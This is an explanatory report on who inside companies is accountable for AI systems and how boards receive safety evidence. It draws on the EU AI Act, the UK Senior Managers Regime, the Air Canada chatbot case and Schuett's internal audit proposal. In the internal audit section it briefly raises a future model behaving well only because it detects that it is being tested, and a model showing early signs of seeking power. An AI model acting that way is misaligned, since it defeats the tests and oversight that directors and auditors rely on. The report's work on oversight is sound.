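# Who Is Accountable for Overseeing AI Systems Inside Organisations, and How Boards Receive Safety Evidence

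## How companies divide responsibility for AI systems, and what counts as safety evidence

Oversight of AI inside a company consists of the arrangements people use to monitor an AI system, decide whether it may run, and report on it to those who direct the business. Both developers and deployers need these arrangements. A developer trains an AI model or builds an AI system, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or services, whoever built it, as an airline does with a chatbot on its website. A company can be both, as when a developer's engineers use its own model to write code.

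Companies have no standard way of assigning responsibility for AI. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), a review by the British standards body, lists four places where companies put the job: a dedicated chief AI officer, an existing executive such as the chief information officer, a council drawn from several departments, or the business unit that uses the system. HSBC appointed its first chief AI officer in 2026, while the drug maker Moderna gave the task to an executive who runs both personnel and technology. BSI found little evidence that any of the four works better than the others, and only limited evidence that companies consistently have clear owners for AI. BSI sells training in AI management, so it could benefit from reporting a gap. Still, in one dataset it cites, covering 3,000 companies, 40% had oversight of AI at board or committee level, but only 12% had policies on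 human oversight of the systems themselves.

The uncertainty extends to which company is accountable for an AI system. Some professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) were sure that the system's provider is accountable. Others thought responsibility had become unclear because so many firms contribute to a system. Interviewees in marketing and business development tended to think accountability lay with outside providers or the compliance department.

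### Boards and the managers they oversee

A company's board of directors is legally responsible for directing it. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other full-time executives, runs the company and reports to the board. Under the G20/OECD corporate governance principles, the board guides strategy, oversees risk management, and chooses the chief executive and replaces them when necessary. Boards give much of the detailed work to committees of a few directors, such as an audit committee, but the whole board normally stays responsible for the decisions. Nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have given AI oversight to a specific committee, according to Thompson, Halverstam and Cooper in *Recent Developments for Directors*.

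Most directors of large companies have no management role. The executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2025) found that 86% of directors in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were independent. The chief executive also chaired the board at 39% of those companies, down from 73% in 2004. Board work is also part-time. Public company directors surveyed by Spencer Stuart (2024) spent an average of 242 hours a year on board duties, or about six working weeks. In an undated Spencer Stuart survey of only 95 directors, the average was 321 hours for each director's most complex board.

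Directors' distance from management helps them judge it but limits what they know about the company. Sharpe (2013) argued in *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom* that outside directors rely almost exclusively on the chief executive for information about the company. Managers choose what to send, the information reflects their biases, deliberate or not, and directors often lack the time and background to digest it. Sharpe's example was Howard Schultz, who had run Starbucks before serving for some years only as its chairman. He later admitted that he had missed the company's strategic missteps: "I should have known more." A director who has never worked at a company starts with less knowledge of it than Schultz had of Starbucks.

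Sharpe wrote about US companies in general and took some figures on board work from a 2007 survey. The OECD's principles include a milder version of the same point, that non-executive directors do not typically have the access to information that key managers have. The OECD suggests putting directors in touch with people such as the internal auditor and the chief risk officer, and letting directors take outside advice at the company's expense.

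### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In this section, responsibility means doing a task, accountability means answering for the result, and liability means paying for the harm, although everyday speech treats the three as near-synonyms. At an airline, a web team might be responsible for keeping a chatbot's answers correct and the head of customer service accountable for how it treats passengers, while the airline itself is liable to a passenger whom the chatbot misleads. Usage varies, and in the OECD's AI principle *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, "responsibility" can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, regardless of who had the task.

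Bovens gives a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European public bodies. An actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens argued that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, adopts this definition. The definition fits companies well because a manager is a forum for their subordinates and an actor before their superiors. Under this definition, a safety report, however frank, makes nobody accountable if directors cannot question it or act on it.

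Authority, the power to approve an action, may belong to yet another person. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) points out that someone can be accountable for a process whose design they cannot change. The paper draws on M. C. Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the visible human operator takes the blame for a failure despite lacking effective control. An employee who supervises an AI system but has no power to switch it off is at serious risk of being blamed in this way.

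So many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider can rarely tell who did what. Bovens and others call this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold accountable the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Legal forums often pursue the organisation, which means they don't have to identify individuals.

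The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, is a clear example. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduced rate within a week, but got no refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

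Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He said the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

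The sum is small and, as Business Law Today noted, this was not a court decision, but it is a useful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Rivers needed to know little about the chatbot to decide the case. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of the chatbot, and Moffatt still won. The outcome did not depend on who wrote the answer, who tested it, or who should have noticed that two parts of the website disagreed. Rivers held the airline liable and left it to decide who inside the company should answer for the mistake.

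One response is that this is appropriate, and that the company should be made to pay and left to organise itself. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) takes that view seriously but argues that a company has to turn its liability into controls before the system acts. The controls may be light for a system that can only read files, but one that can change settings and submit work by itself needs controls that prevent harm and must leave evidence for later review.

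### What counts as safety evidence

Safety evidence is any information that bears on whether a system is safe enough to use. It comes in several forms.

| Kind of evidence | What it is | Who usually produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what a system can do or how it behaves, for example whether a model will help with a dangerous request | Engineers, or outside testers |
| Monitoring data | Records of what the system does once people are using it, with alerts for unusual behaviour | The team that runs the system |
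| Incident report | An account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, and of the company's response | The team involved, or a response team |
| Audit finding | A conclusion on whether a control works as the company claims | Internal auditors, who are independent of the teams they examine and report to the board, or an outside firm |
| Staff warning | A concern that an employee raises with a manager or through a confidential channel | Any employee |
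| System card | A document that a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards | The developer |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | The company that wants to release or use the system |

System cards and safety cases draw on the other kinds of evidence, so they have the same weaknesses. For example, a system card can accurately report an evaluation that missed a problem.

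Safety evidence also goes out of date, some of it faster than the rest. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compared audits of different parts of an AI developer. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who has the power to make decisions last longest. But the longest-lasting findings are also the least direct evidence about the system itself. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the US credit-reporting company, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies before its 2017 data breach, but which investigators found had failed to patch vulnerabilities it knew about. A director who read only the policies would have seen little wrong. Boards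 therefore want assurance, which is an evidence-backed statement by someone independent that a control works in practice.

### From an engineer's test to a board committee

Staff far below the board produce most safety evidence. In an invented example, an airline plans to let its chatbot decide refund claims. An engineer runs 500 test conversations, and the chatbot decides 15 of them wrongly. Eleven of those errors are in the 50 conversations about a death in the family. The overall error rate is 3%, but it is 22% for bereaved passengers and under 1% for everyone else.

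The engineer reports all of this to the team lead. The team lead has a target of 95% accuracy, reports the result as 97%, and leaves out the pattern in the errors. The risk function, the staff who oversee risks across the company, then receives scores for dozens of systems and turns each one into a colour. It marks this system green and leaves out both the number and the engineer's note that every test conversation was in English.

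The engineer asks for another month of testing, but an executive with a launch date to meet decides against it. The same executive then writes the quarterly paper for the board's risk committee. The paper says that testing is complete, so the directors never learn that anyone disagreed. Nobody who ran the test is at the committee's meeting, and by then the chatbot has been deciding claims for six weeks, so it is also too late for the directors to decide whether it should launch.

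Nobody in this example lies, and some filtering is necessary because a director with 242 hours a year cannot read 500 transcripts for every system. Sharpe's work applies only to the executive's step. It describes how managers identify a problem, analyse it and often choose the response, which the board then approves using information that management has screened. For the lower steps, the example shows how a company could lose information, but it is not evidence of how often companies do.

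Evidence can also reach directors without passing through the team lead, the risk function or the executive. The OECD's principles treat it as good practice for internal auditors to report to an independent audit committee of the board, which could then receive an audit of the refund test directly. The principles also recommend that such a committee, or an equivalent body, give employees a confidential contact point for concerns about unethical or illegal behaviour. The engineer could use it to send a warning if it also accepts safety concerns.

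### Who should hold oversight?

There are four main ways to divide responsibility for AI systems, and a company can combine them. The first is to name a system owner who answers for each AI system in use, with a senior executive above them. This directly addresses the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a system that no one answers for it. But a company that names people without giving them authority will create crumple zones, people who take the blame for failures they could not prevent. The second way is to separate the people who run a system from those who check it, as the three lines model does with operating teams, risk specialists and internal auditors. The third is to place oversight with the board, because it can overrule and replace the chief executive. The fourth is to rely on outside auditors who do not work for management and on laws that management cannot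 waive.

Which of these deserves the most weight depends largely on four questions.

1. Does bad news reach directors? If managers filter it out, a board's formal powers are worth little, and the case for independent channels grows.
2. Can directors review safety documents in time? Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate from 2024 that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, which leaves little room for a committee that meets quarterly.
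3. Can directors judge the evidence, and will they use their power to stop a system? A committee may receive an accurate report promptly and still not understand it, or understand it and approve the launch anyway.
4. Can a company build accountability while the system is already in use? If it can, a deployer might start with a named owner and add checks as it learns. If it cannot, the system has to wait until the owner, the checks and the route to the board are in place.

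## The case for naming individuals: system owners and responsible executives

The main reason for naming individuals is that when several people share a duty, each can assume someone else is carrying it out. In the airline example, an engineer, a team lead, the risk function and an executive all handled the results of the refund test, but none of them was accountable for the chatbot, as a system owner would have been. An owner who expects to explain any failure has a strong reason to ask, before the launch, why every test conversation was in English. Naming someone also saves time when something goes wrong, because staff know whom to call and the board knows whom to question.

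The owner of one system can't oversee a company's whole use of AI. A chatbot's owner, for example, can't settle a dispute between two departments or fund a monitoring team, and may not know that five other systems depend on the same supplier. Supporters of naming individuals therefore also want a named executive above the system owners. The same idea applies to AI developers. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to assign responsibility for managing severe risks.

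### Human overseers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require many ordinary companies to assign particular people to oversee an AI system. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who can have a loan (Annex III lists these uses), or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift (Annex I lists the relevant product laws).

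The Act divides oversight between two companies. The European Commission's edition of *Article 14* sets out the duties of the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is running. Overseers need to be able to understand its limits, spot unusual behaviour, interpret and overrule its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or similar control. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer.

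The European Commission's edition of *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to individuals who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and promptly inform the provider and the national authority.

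The requirement for authority is especially important. Even a well-trained employee who notices a fault lacks authority if they have to ask the sales director before stopping the system.

Still, the Act does not require a system owner. A bank could comply with this part of Article 26 by assigning forty credit officers to review scores, even if nobody answered for the scoring system as a whole. Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff. It lists the outsiders they must tell about a problem but doesn't mention any executive or director. Companies may also treat the duty as paperwork. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Such a chart doesn't show whether anyone on it can stop the system.

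These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for the uses in Annex III on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days earlier with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

Systems already on the market or in use before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never come under Article 26. The amendments did not change the wording on competence, training, authority and support, but they weakened a separate duty on staff training. Companies previously had to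 ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Filling in the names for one system

In another invented example, an Irish bank buys a credit-scoring system for personal loans. The system recommends approving or refusing each application, and a credit officer reviews every recommended refusal. The bank fills in a short table before launch.

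| Question | Who | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the system? | The head of consumer lending, as system owner | Test results for each group of applicants, and the power to refuse a launch. Each approval covers one version, so an update from the provider needs a new one |
| Who monitors it? | A credit-risk analyst, with a named deputy for evenings and weekends | Daily approval rates for each group, with alarm levels that the bank sets before launch |
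| Who checks individual decisions? | The credit officers | Training on the system's known weaknesses, time to read each file, and permission to overrule the score |
| Who can switch it off? | The analyst, the deputy or the owner, but only the owner can restart it | A switch that someone has tested, and enough staff to handle applications by hand |
| Who hears about problems? | The owner within an hour, the chief risk officer the same day, and the provider and the national authority promptly if the risk is serious. The board's risk committee hears about every shutdown | Phone numbers, and a written rule on what counts as serious |

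On a Saturday morning, the deputy sees that the approval rate for applicants under 25 has fallen overnight from 40% to 12%. The provider had updated the system on Friday. The deputy switches it off and phones the owner, and staff process the weekend's applications by hand. In a bank without the table, the alert goes to a shared inbox. On Monday the lending department assumes that IT will deal with it, and IT assumes that the risk team will. If 100 people under 25 apply each day and the fall is an error, the system wrongly recommends refusing 28 of them a day until somebody acts. The credit officers may not notice, because each refusal can look reasonable by itself.

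The bank lets the deputy stop the system without permission because a needless shutdown only slows lending for a weekend, while a delay could lead to unfair refusals for hundreds of people. The owner also has more reason than the deputy to hesitate, particularly if their bonus depends on the number of loans. Requiring the owner to approve the restart makes one named person responsible for judging that the problem is fixed.

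Companies may neglect the last row of the table. In Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), only 54% of organisations said they regularly reported on AI governance to their board or an equivalent body. Schellman sells AI assessments, and its article gives no sample size.

Under Article 26, a bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets the AI Act's duty to monitor the system. Oversight of a bank's AI therefore depends heavily on how well financial law holds people accountable. The UK has gone further than most countries in making named executives accountable under its financial rules.

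### The UK Senior Managers Regime

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis, when public confidence in financial regulation was low. Two regulators run it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Before appointing someone to a senior management role, a firm must get a regulator's approval and submit a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person is accountable for.

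If the firm then breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulator can take action against them personally. One ground for action, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, is that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. The regulator has to prove that failure. A manager who took sensible precautions is not liable just because something went wrong, even if the firm is.

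An IT failure at the British bank TSB suggests how the test could apply to an AI system that a bank buys from a supplier. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers lost access to their money. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its supplier properly or had enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The supplier ran the platform, but Abarca was responsible for the bank's oversight of it. An executive who accepts a provider's word that an update to a credit-scoring system is safe could be in a similar position.

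The PRA also uses the regime in its rules on models, *Model Risk Management Principles for Banks* (2023), which bankers usually call SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Each bank should keep a list of its models, rank them by importance, and have each one checked by people who did not build it. It should also make one or more senior managers responsible for the whole arrangement and record this in their statements of responsibilities. Below them, each model has named people, and those who own, develop and use it remain responsible for their own part.

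The regulators do not propose AI-specific rules. According to a separate briefing by Addleshaw Goddard, they think existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime and SS1/23, already apply to AI and can deal with its risks, though they accept that firms need more clarity on how the rules apply. One risk of relying on general rules is that a bank could have an executive who answers for its credit models but none who clearly answers for an AI agent in customer service.

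It is also unclear what "reasonable steps" means for AI. According to *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, by the consultancy FD Capital, FCA director David Geale told Parliament's Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI. FD Capital describes the difficulty for a manager whose model changes every week and contains parts the firm doesn't control. It knew of no enforcement case that had set a precedent for AI.

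The Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance it expects from senior managers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. In October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, thought the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects, as Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports. The next month, the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers keep their legal obligations when they use agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

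The FCA defends its approach by arguing that general principles keep up with technology better than detailed rules. Its chair, Ashley Alder, called the approach "critical" to keeping pace with change, as reported in International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase*. The argument is reasonable, since a detailed rule written for 2024's chatbots would be little help with 2026's agents. But an executive who doesn't know what the regulator will accept may spend more effort on documents that protect them than on the system itself.

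Official evaluations have supported the principle of individual accountability but have been more critical of the paperwork. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, a large majority of surveyed firms said the regime had improved people's behaviour, though they had good reason to give their own regulator a positive answer. In April 2026, the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* concluded that several of the legal requirements had not improved governance or conduct. The government and the regulators want to halve the burden of the regime while keeping individual accountability. One planned change is to remove the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from legislation and let the regulators write their own. Parliament still has to pass the necessary law.

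The consultation behind these plans drew only 58 responses, many from firms that pay for compliance. The sharpest complaints were about the part of the regime that requires firms to certify less senior staff every year as fit for their jobs. Firms with many such staff described thousands of assessments, and several respondents considered the certificate a formality. Some respondents warned, however, that cutting too many senior manager roles could leave gaps or overburden the remaining managers.

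For companies that use AI, a short list of people with real power is probably worthwhile, but an annual certificate for everyone who works with an AI system probably isn't. Neither evaluation measured whether firms with clearer responsibilities had fewer failures, so the case for the regime still rests mostly on opinion and reasoning.

### Chief AI officers

A company that wants a named executive for AI can create a new job, as the US government has done across its agencies. In March 2024 the White House budget office required federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the Trump administration kept the role in its new instructions, M-25-21, in April 2025.

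Chief AI officers have to promote the use of AI as well as manage its risks. Under M-25-21, agencies must follow minimum practices, such as testing before use and continued monitoring, for AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, but must explain why in writing and report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget. This leaves a record of who accepted which risk, though the same officer is under pressure to expand AI use.

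Companies often give responsibility for AI to someone who already has another role. Schellman found that 42% of organisations gave decisions about buying and adopting AI to the chief information officer or head of IT. Another 16% gave them to a chief data officer or chief AI officer, and 10% to the chief executive.

Few chief executives or directors think that a chief AI officer should lead AI strategy. The share was below 10% in both groups in *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), a survey by the consulting firm BCG. BCG says this is because every senior executive has a part to play.

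There is good reason to be cautious about the role of chief AI officer, because AI is used in lending, hiring, customer service and much else, and the heads of those departments usually control the budgets and staff. A chief AI officer who cannot stop the lending department from launching a system cannot usefully answer for it. The title works best for someone who sets common rules, keeps the list of systems and their owners, and can block a launch. The department head can then be the owner of each system the department uses.

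### What the 2026 surveys asked

One widely reported survey suggested that boards and executives disagree about who is in charge of AI. In *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree*, Gerut (2026) reported that 90% of directors placed responsibility for leading AI with the C-suite (top executives whose titles begin with "chief") and the executives who report to it. The C-suite executives were split four ways on who was responsible.

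The figures come from Pearl Meyer's *While AI Is Advancing, Leadership Systems Are Not* (2026). Pearl Meyer, which advises companies on pay and leadership, surveyed 108 people in February and March 2026. Only 11 were directors, so "90% of directors" means ten people. Pearl Meyer asked respondents at which leadership level "the most attention and capability" was required to manage AI effectively at the time, not who owned AI or was accountable for it.

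| Level chosen | Directors (11 people) | C-suite executives (41 people) |
|---|---|---|
| C-suite | 45% | 32% |
| One level below the C-suite | 45% | 22% |
| Leaders of business units | 9% | 27% |
| Heads of functions such as HR, finance and legal | 0% | 17% |

Of the executives, 54% chose one of the top two levels, so they disagree less than the headline suggests. Someone could also think that business units need the most skill with AI and still want one executive to be accountable for it. Peter Thies of Pearl Meyer told Gerut that executives worry less about ownership because so many of them have something to do with AI. Sharing the work this way still leaves open who is accountable when it goes wrong.

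A second survey, Pearl Meyer's *AI Execution Puts Executive Confidence to the Test* (2026), drew 116 responses in May and June to the statement "Our organization consistently has clear executive ownership for AI-related decisions." Only 34% of C-suite executives agreed, compared with 53% of directors and 57% of people below the C-suite. The groups were again small. Another question in the survey was answered by 19 directors and 35 C-suite executives, which would make that 34% about a dozen people. The result is still worrying, because C-suite executives should know who owns AI decisions, and they were the least likely to agree that ownership was consistently clear. If this holds more widely, some boards believe they have an accountable executive when their executives do not think so.

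BCG's much larger survey covered 351 chief executives and 274 directors from companies with revenue of at least $100 million. BCG asked them who "should be ultimately accountable" for strategic business decisions about AI and who "actually sets" them. BCG reports that most people in both groups wanted the executive leadership team to be accountable. In practice, 47% of chief executives said they led on AI themselves, and 39% of directors said the chief executive did.

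The two halves of BCG's question are not quite comparable, since one is about accountability and the other is about making decisions. The most common answer, the executive leadership team, is also a problem for anyone who wants named individuals. Such a team might have ten members, and if all ten are accountable, each can again assume that another is paying attention.

These questions are all about strategy, skills or decisions in general, so we can't learn from them who could stop a harmful system, or whether companies with clear owners have fewer incidents. The surveys are decent evidence that companies are confused about ownership, but not that naming an owner makes AI safer.

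### When the nearest person takes the blame

A serious objection to naming people is that the person named may have been unable to prevent the failure. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One example is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots, who were used to the automation flying the plane, suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. Much of the later attention went to their mistakes.

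The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car shows the same danger. An Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. US accident investigators attributed the crash mainly to Vasquez's inattention, but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers. Uber had recently cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

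Vasquez had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, so the blame fell on someone with some control. But managers decided to have one person watch a mostly reliable machine for hours.

Supporters of named accountability can reply that this is a reason to choose the right person. In the Uber case, the system owner would have been the manager who decided how many people sat in each car. The Senior Managers Regime does this by placing responsibility on executives, who control budgets and staffing. Article 26 addresses the problem at lower levels of the organisation by requiring that overseers have authority and support as well as duties.

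The reply works only if companies give owners the power to delay or stop a system, and a company under pressure can easily give a junior employee the title of owner. Directors could check by asking when an owner last delayed or stopped a system, and what happened to that person afterwards. If no owner has ever done so, every system may have worked well, or the owners may lack the power to intervene.

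### Whether human overseers catch errors

Even an overseer with full authority can stop a system only if they notice that something is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. He also argued that the policies cause harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and shifts blame away from the people who chose them.

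Some of the evidence comes from experiments by Green and Yiling Chen in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). People recruited online used an algorithm's risk score to help them predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court, or whether borrowers would repay a loan. They could not judge well how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were. They did not rely on the algorithm more when it was right and less when it was wrong, and their use of it showed bias. Trained credit officers might do better, but the participants also didn't face the time pressure of reviewing a hundred files a day.

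More accurate AI could make human oversight less effective. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on older research into automation to argue that people trust accurate systems more, and that this trust makes them less likely to notice failures. A credit officer who has seen 500 correct scores in a row will probably not check the next one carefully. The essay criticises Article 14 of the Act for not dealing with this seriously. Article 14 mentions automation bias but only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, and awareness doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

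The best reply is that a system owner does a different job from the people who check individual outputs. Green and Chen tested people who judged one case at a time. In the bank example, the deputy caught the fault because the approval rate for a whole group had changed, which was much easier to see than an error in a single file. An owner can also reject a system before launch, add staff or narrow what the system does. Green's findings are strong evidence against relying on the credit officers as the main safeguard, but much weaker evidence on whether somebody should own the system.

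Green's own proposal is also compatible with naming owners. He wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting it. A lender could run a similar check by secretly adding applications with known scoring errors to the officers' queue. Suppose each officer reviews 100 files a day, the score is badly wrong in four of them, and the test shows that officers catch one error in four. Each officer would then let through three bad decisions a day, and the owner would know that human review is a weak safeguard.

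The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing the cases in which staff overrule a system. This is useful, but organisations also need a test like the lender's, because if officers very rarely overrule the system, it could mean that the scores are excellent or that the officers have stopped reading the files.

### An owner with a reason to say yes

Owners can also have a conflict of interest. Schellman points out that the executive who decides to buy an AI tool often also answers for any failure, and so has an incentive to rate their decision as low-risk. Chief executives in BCG's survey believed that more than a third of their performance evaluation depended on meeting targets for financial returns from AI, though directors put the share at about a quarter. In the bank example, the head of consumer lending knows the credit-scoring system best, but also gains most from a quick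 launch.

Personal liability gives executives a reason to be careful, since they could be fined. However, the rewards for launching usually come sooner and are more certain than a penalty, which may take years. The PRA fined Abarca five years after TSB's failure.

Schellman proposes keeping one executive accountable but bringing in people from security, compliance, legal and other departments, who may notice risks that the executive has missed. This should improve the decision, but it won't be enough if those people can only advise, because the executive can still overrule them, as the airline's executive overruled the engineer who wanted another month of testing.

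## The case for separate control teams and internal audit

At the airline, the executive who wanted to launch the chatbot also decided it needed no more testing, and then told the board about it. Supporters of separate control teams think the mistake was giving one person all three jobs. They believe nobody should check their own work, so one group should run a system, another should oversee its risks, and a third should audit both. They also want the auditors to report to the board, because an auditor who answers only to the chief executive is checking their own boss.

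The case for separate control teams and internal audit holds even when everyone is honest. People who have spent a year building a model want it to succeed, and they may read an unclear test result in its favour without noticing. Naming a system owner doesn't solve this, since the owner is often one of those people.

### The three lines model at an AI developer

Most listed companies divide the work according to the three lines model, as Schuett (2023) reports in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The model is especially popular in finance. Schuett applies it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. At such a company, the lines could look like this:

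| Line | Who is in it | What they produce | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: builds and runs the models | Research and product teams, and the executives who lead them | The models, their safeguards and most of the test results | The chief executive |
| Second: oversees risk | A risk team under a chief risk officer | Risk assessments, monitoring, and challenges to the first line's conclusions | The chief executive, with reports to the board on the level of risk |
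| Third: audits both | Internal auditors under a chief audit executive | Findings on whether the other two lines' work can be relied on | The board, usually through its audit committee |

The research and product teams remain responsible for managing the risks they create. Outside auditors and regulators give the board further assurance. They are not part of the three lines and are more independent than any employee.

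In a hypothetical example, a developer's rules require stronger security for any model that can complete more than 20 out of 100 hacking tasks. The research team tests a new model, which completes 17. The risk team repeats the test, giving the model better tools and more time, and it completes 24. The chief risk officer tells the chief executive and the board that the model is over the limit.

The internal auditors review the last six releases rather than running the test a third time. They find that the risk team repeated the research team's tests for only four, because the other two had fixed launch dates. All four repeats gave a higher score than the original test. The chief audit executive tells the audit committee that the research team's scores tend to be too low, and that two models launched without a second test.

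The directors need both reports. The chief risk officer tells them how dangerous the new model is, and the chief audit executive tells them how far to trust the company's test results in general. Without the auditors, they would not have known that the company skipped the second test for two releases.

### Schuett's argument for internal auditors

Schuett starts from the problem Sharpe described, that part-time directors depend on executives for their information. Internal auditors give the board a source that doesn't work for those executives. Schuett uses "internal audit" in its narrow sense, for a permanent team whose job is to inform the board independently of executives. A developer whose engineers review each other's models has internal checks but not internal audit in this sense.

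According to Schuett, internal auditors would be most useful for finding safety practices that don't work. A developer's tests can mislead because they may not cover a particular danger, their results may not carry over from the laboratory to real use, and the people who run them often built the model. A future model might also behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. Auditors could examine how the developer chooses its tests and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results.

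Internal auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety policy. Several developers have promised to pause work on a model if their safeguards are too weak for what it can do. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company is following the policy only superficially.

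Schuett also thinks internal auditors could receive warnings from staff. Suppose an engineer believes a model is showing early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for saying so. The auditors don't work for the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Because they are inside the company, the engineer can show them confidential material without leaking it. Schuett accepts that this is not a typical job for internal auditors.

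Schuett concedes that the proposal has three weaknesses.

- **Friction.** Auditors take up people's time and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. Schuett replies that rushing is also expensive, and points out that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.
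- **Capture.** Auditors are supposed to be independent of senior management, but executives often find informal ways to influence them.
- **Skill.** An audit is only as good as the auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing.

Capture seems the most serious of the three, because directors can see a delay or a shortage of skills but can't tell a captured auditor's report from an honest one. The report may even reassure directors who would otherwise have asked questions. The board can reduce the danger by deciding for itself whom to appoint as chief audit executive, what to pay them and when to dismiss them. Schuett proposes adding outside auditors and, eventually, regulation.

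More checking isn't always better. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", which sets in when a board receives uncoordinated reports from compliance staff, internal auditors and outside firms. Directors may read a great deal and still miss a gap that every team assumed another was covering. Schuett wants these groups to use the same terms and risk categories, and to submit joint reports where they can.

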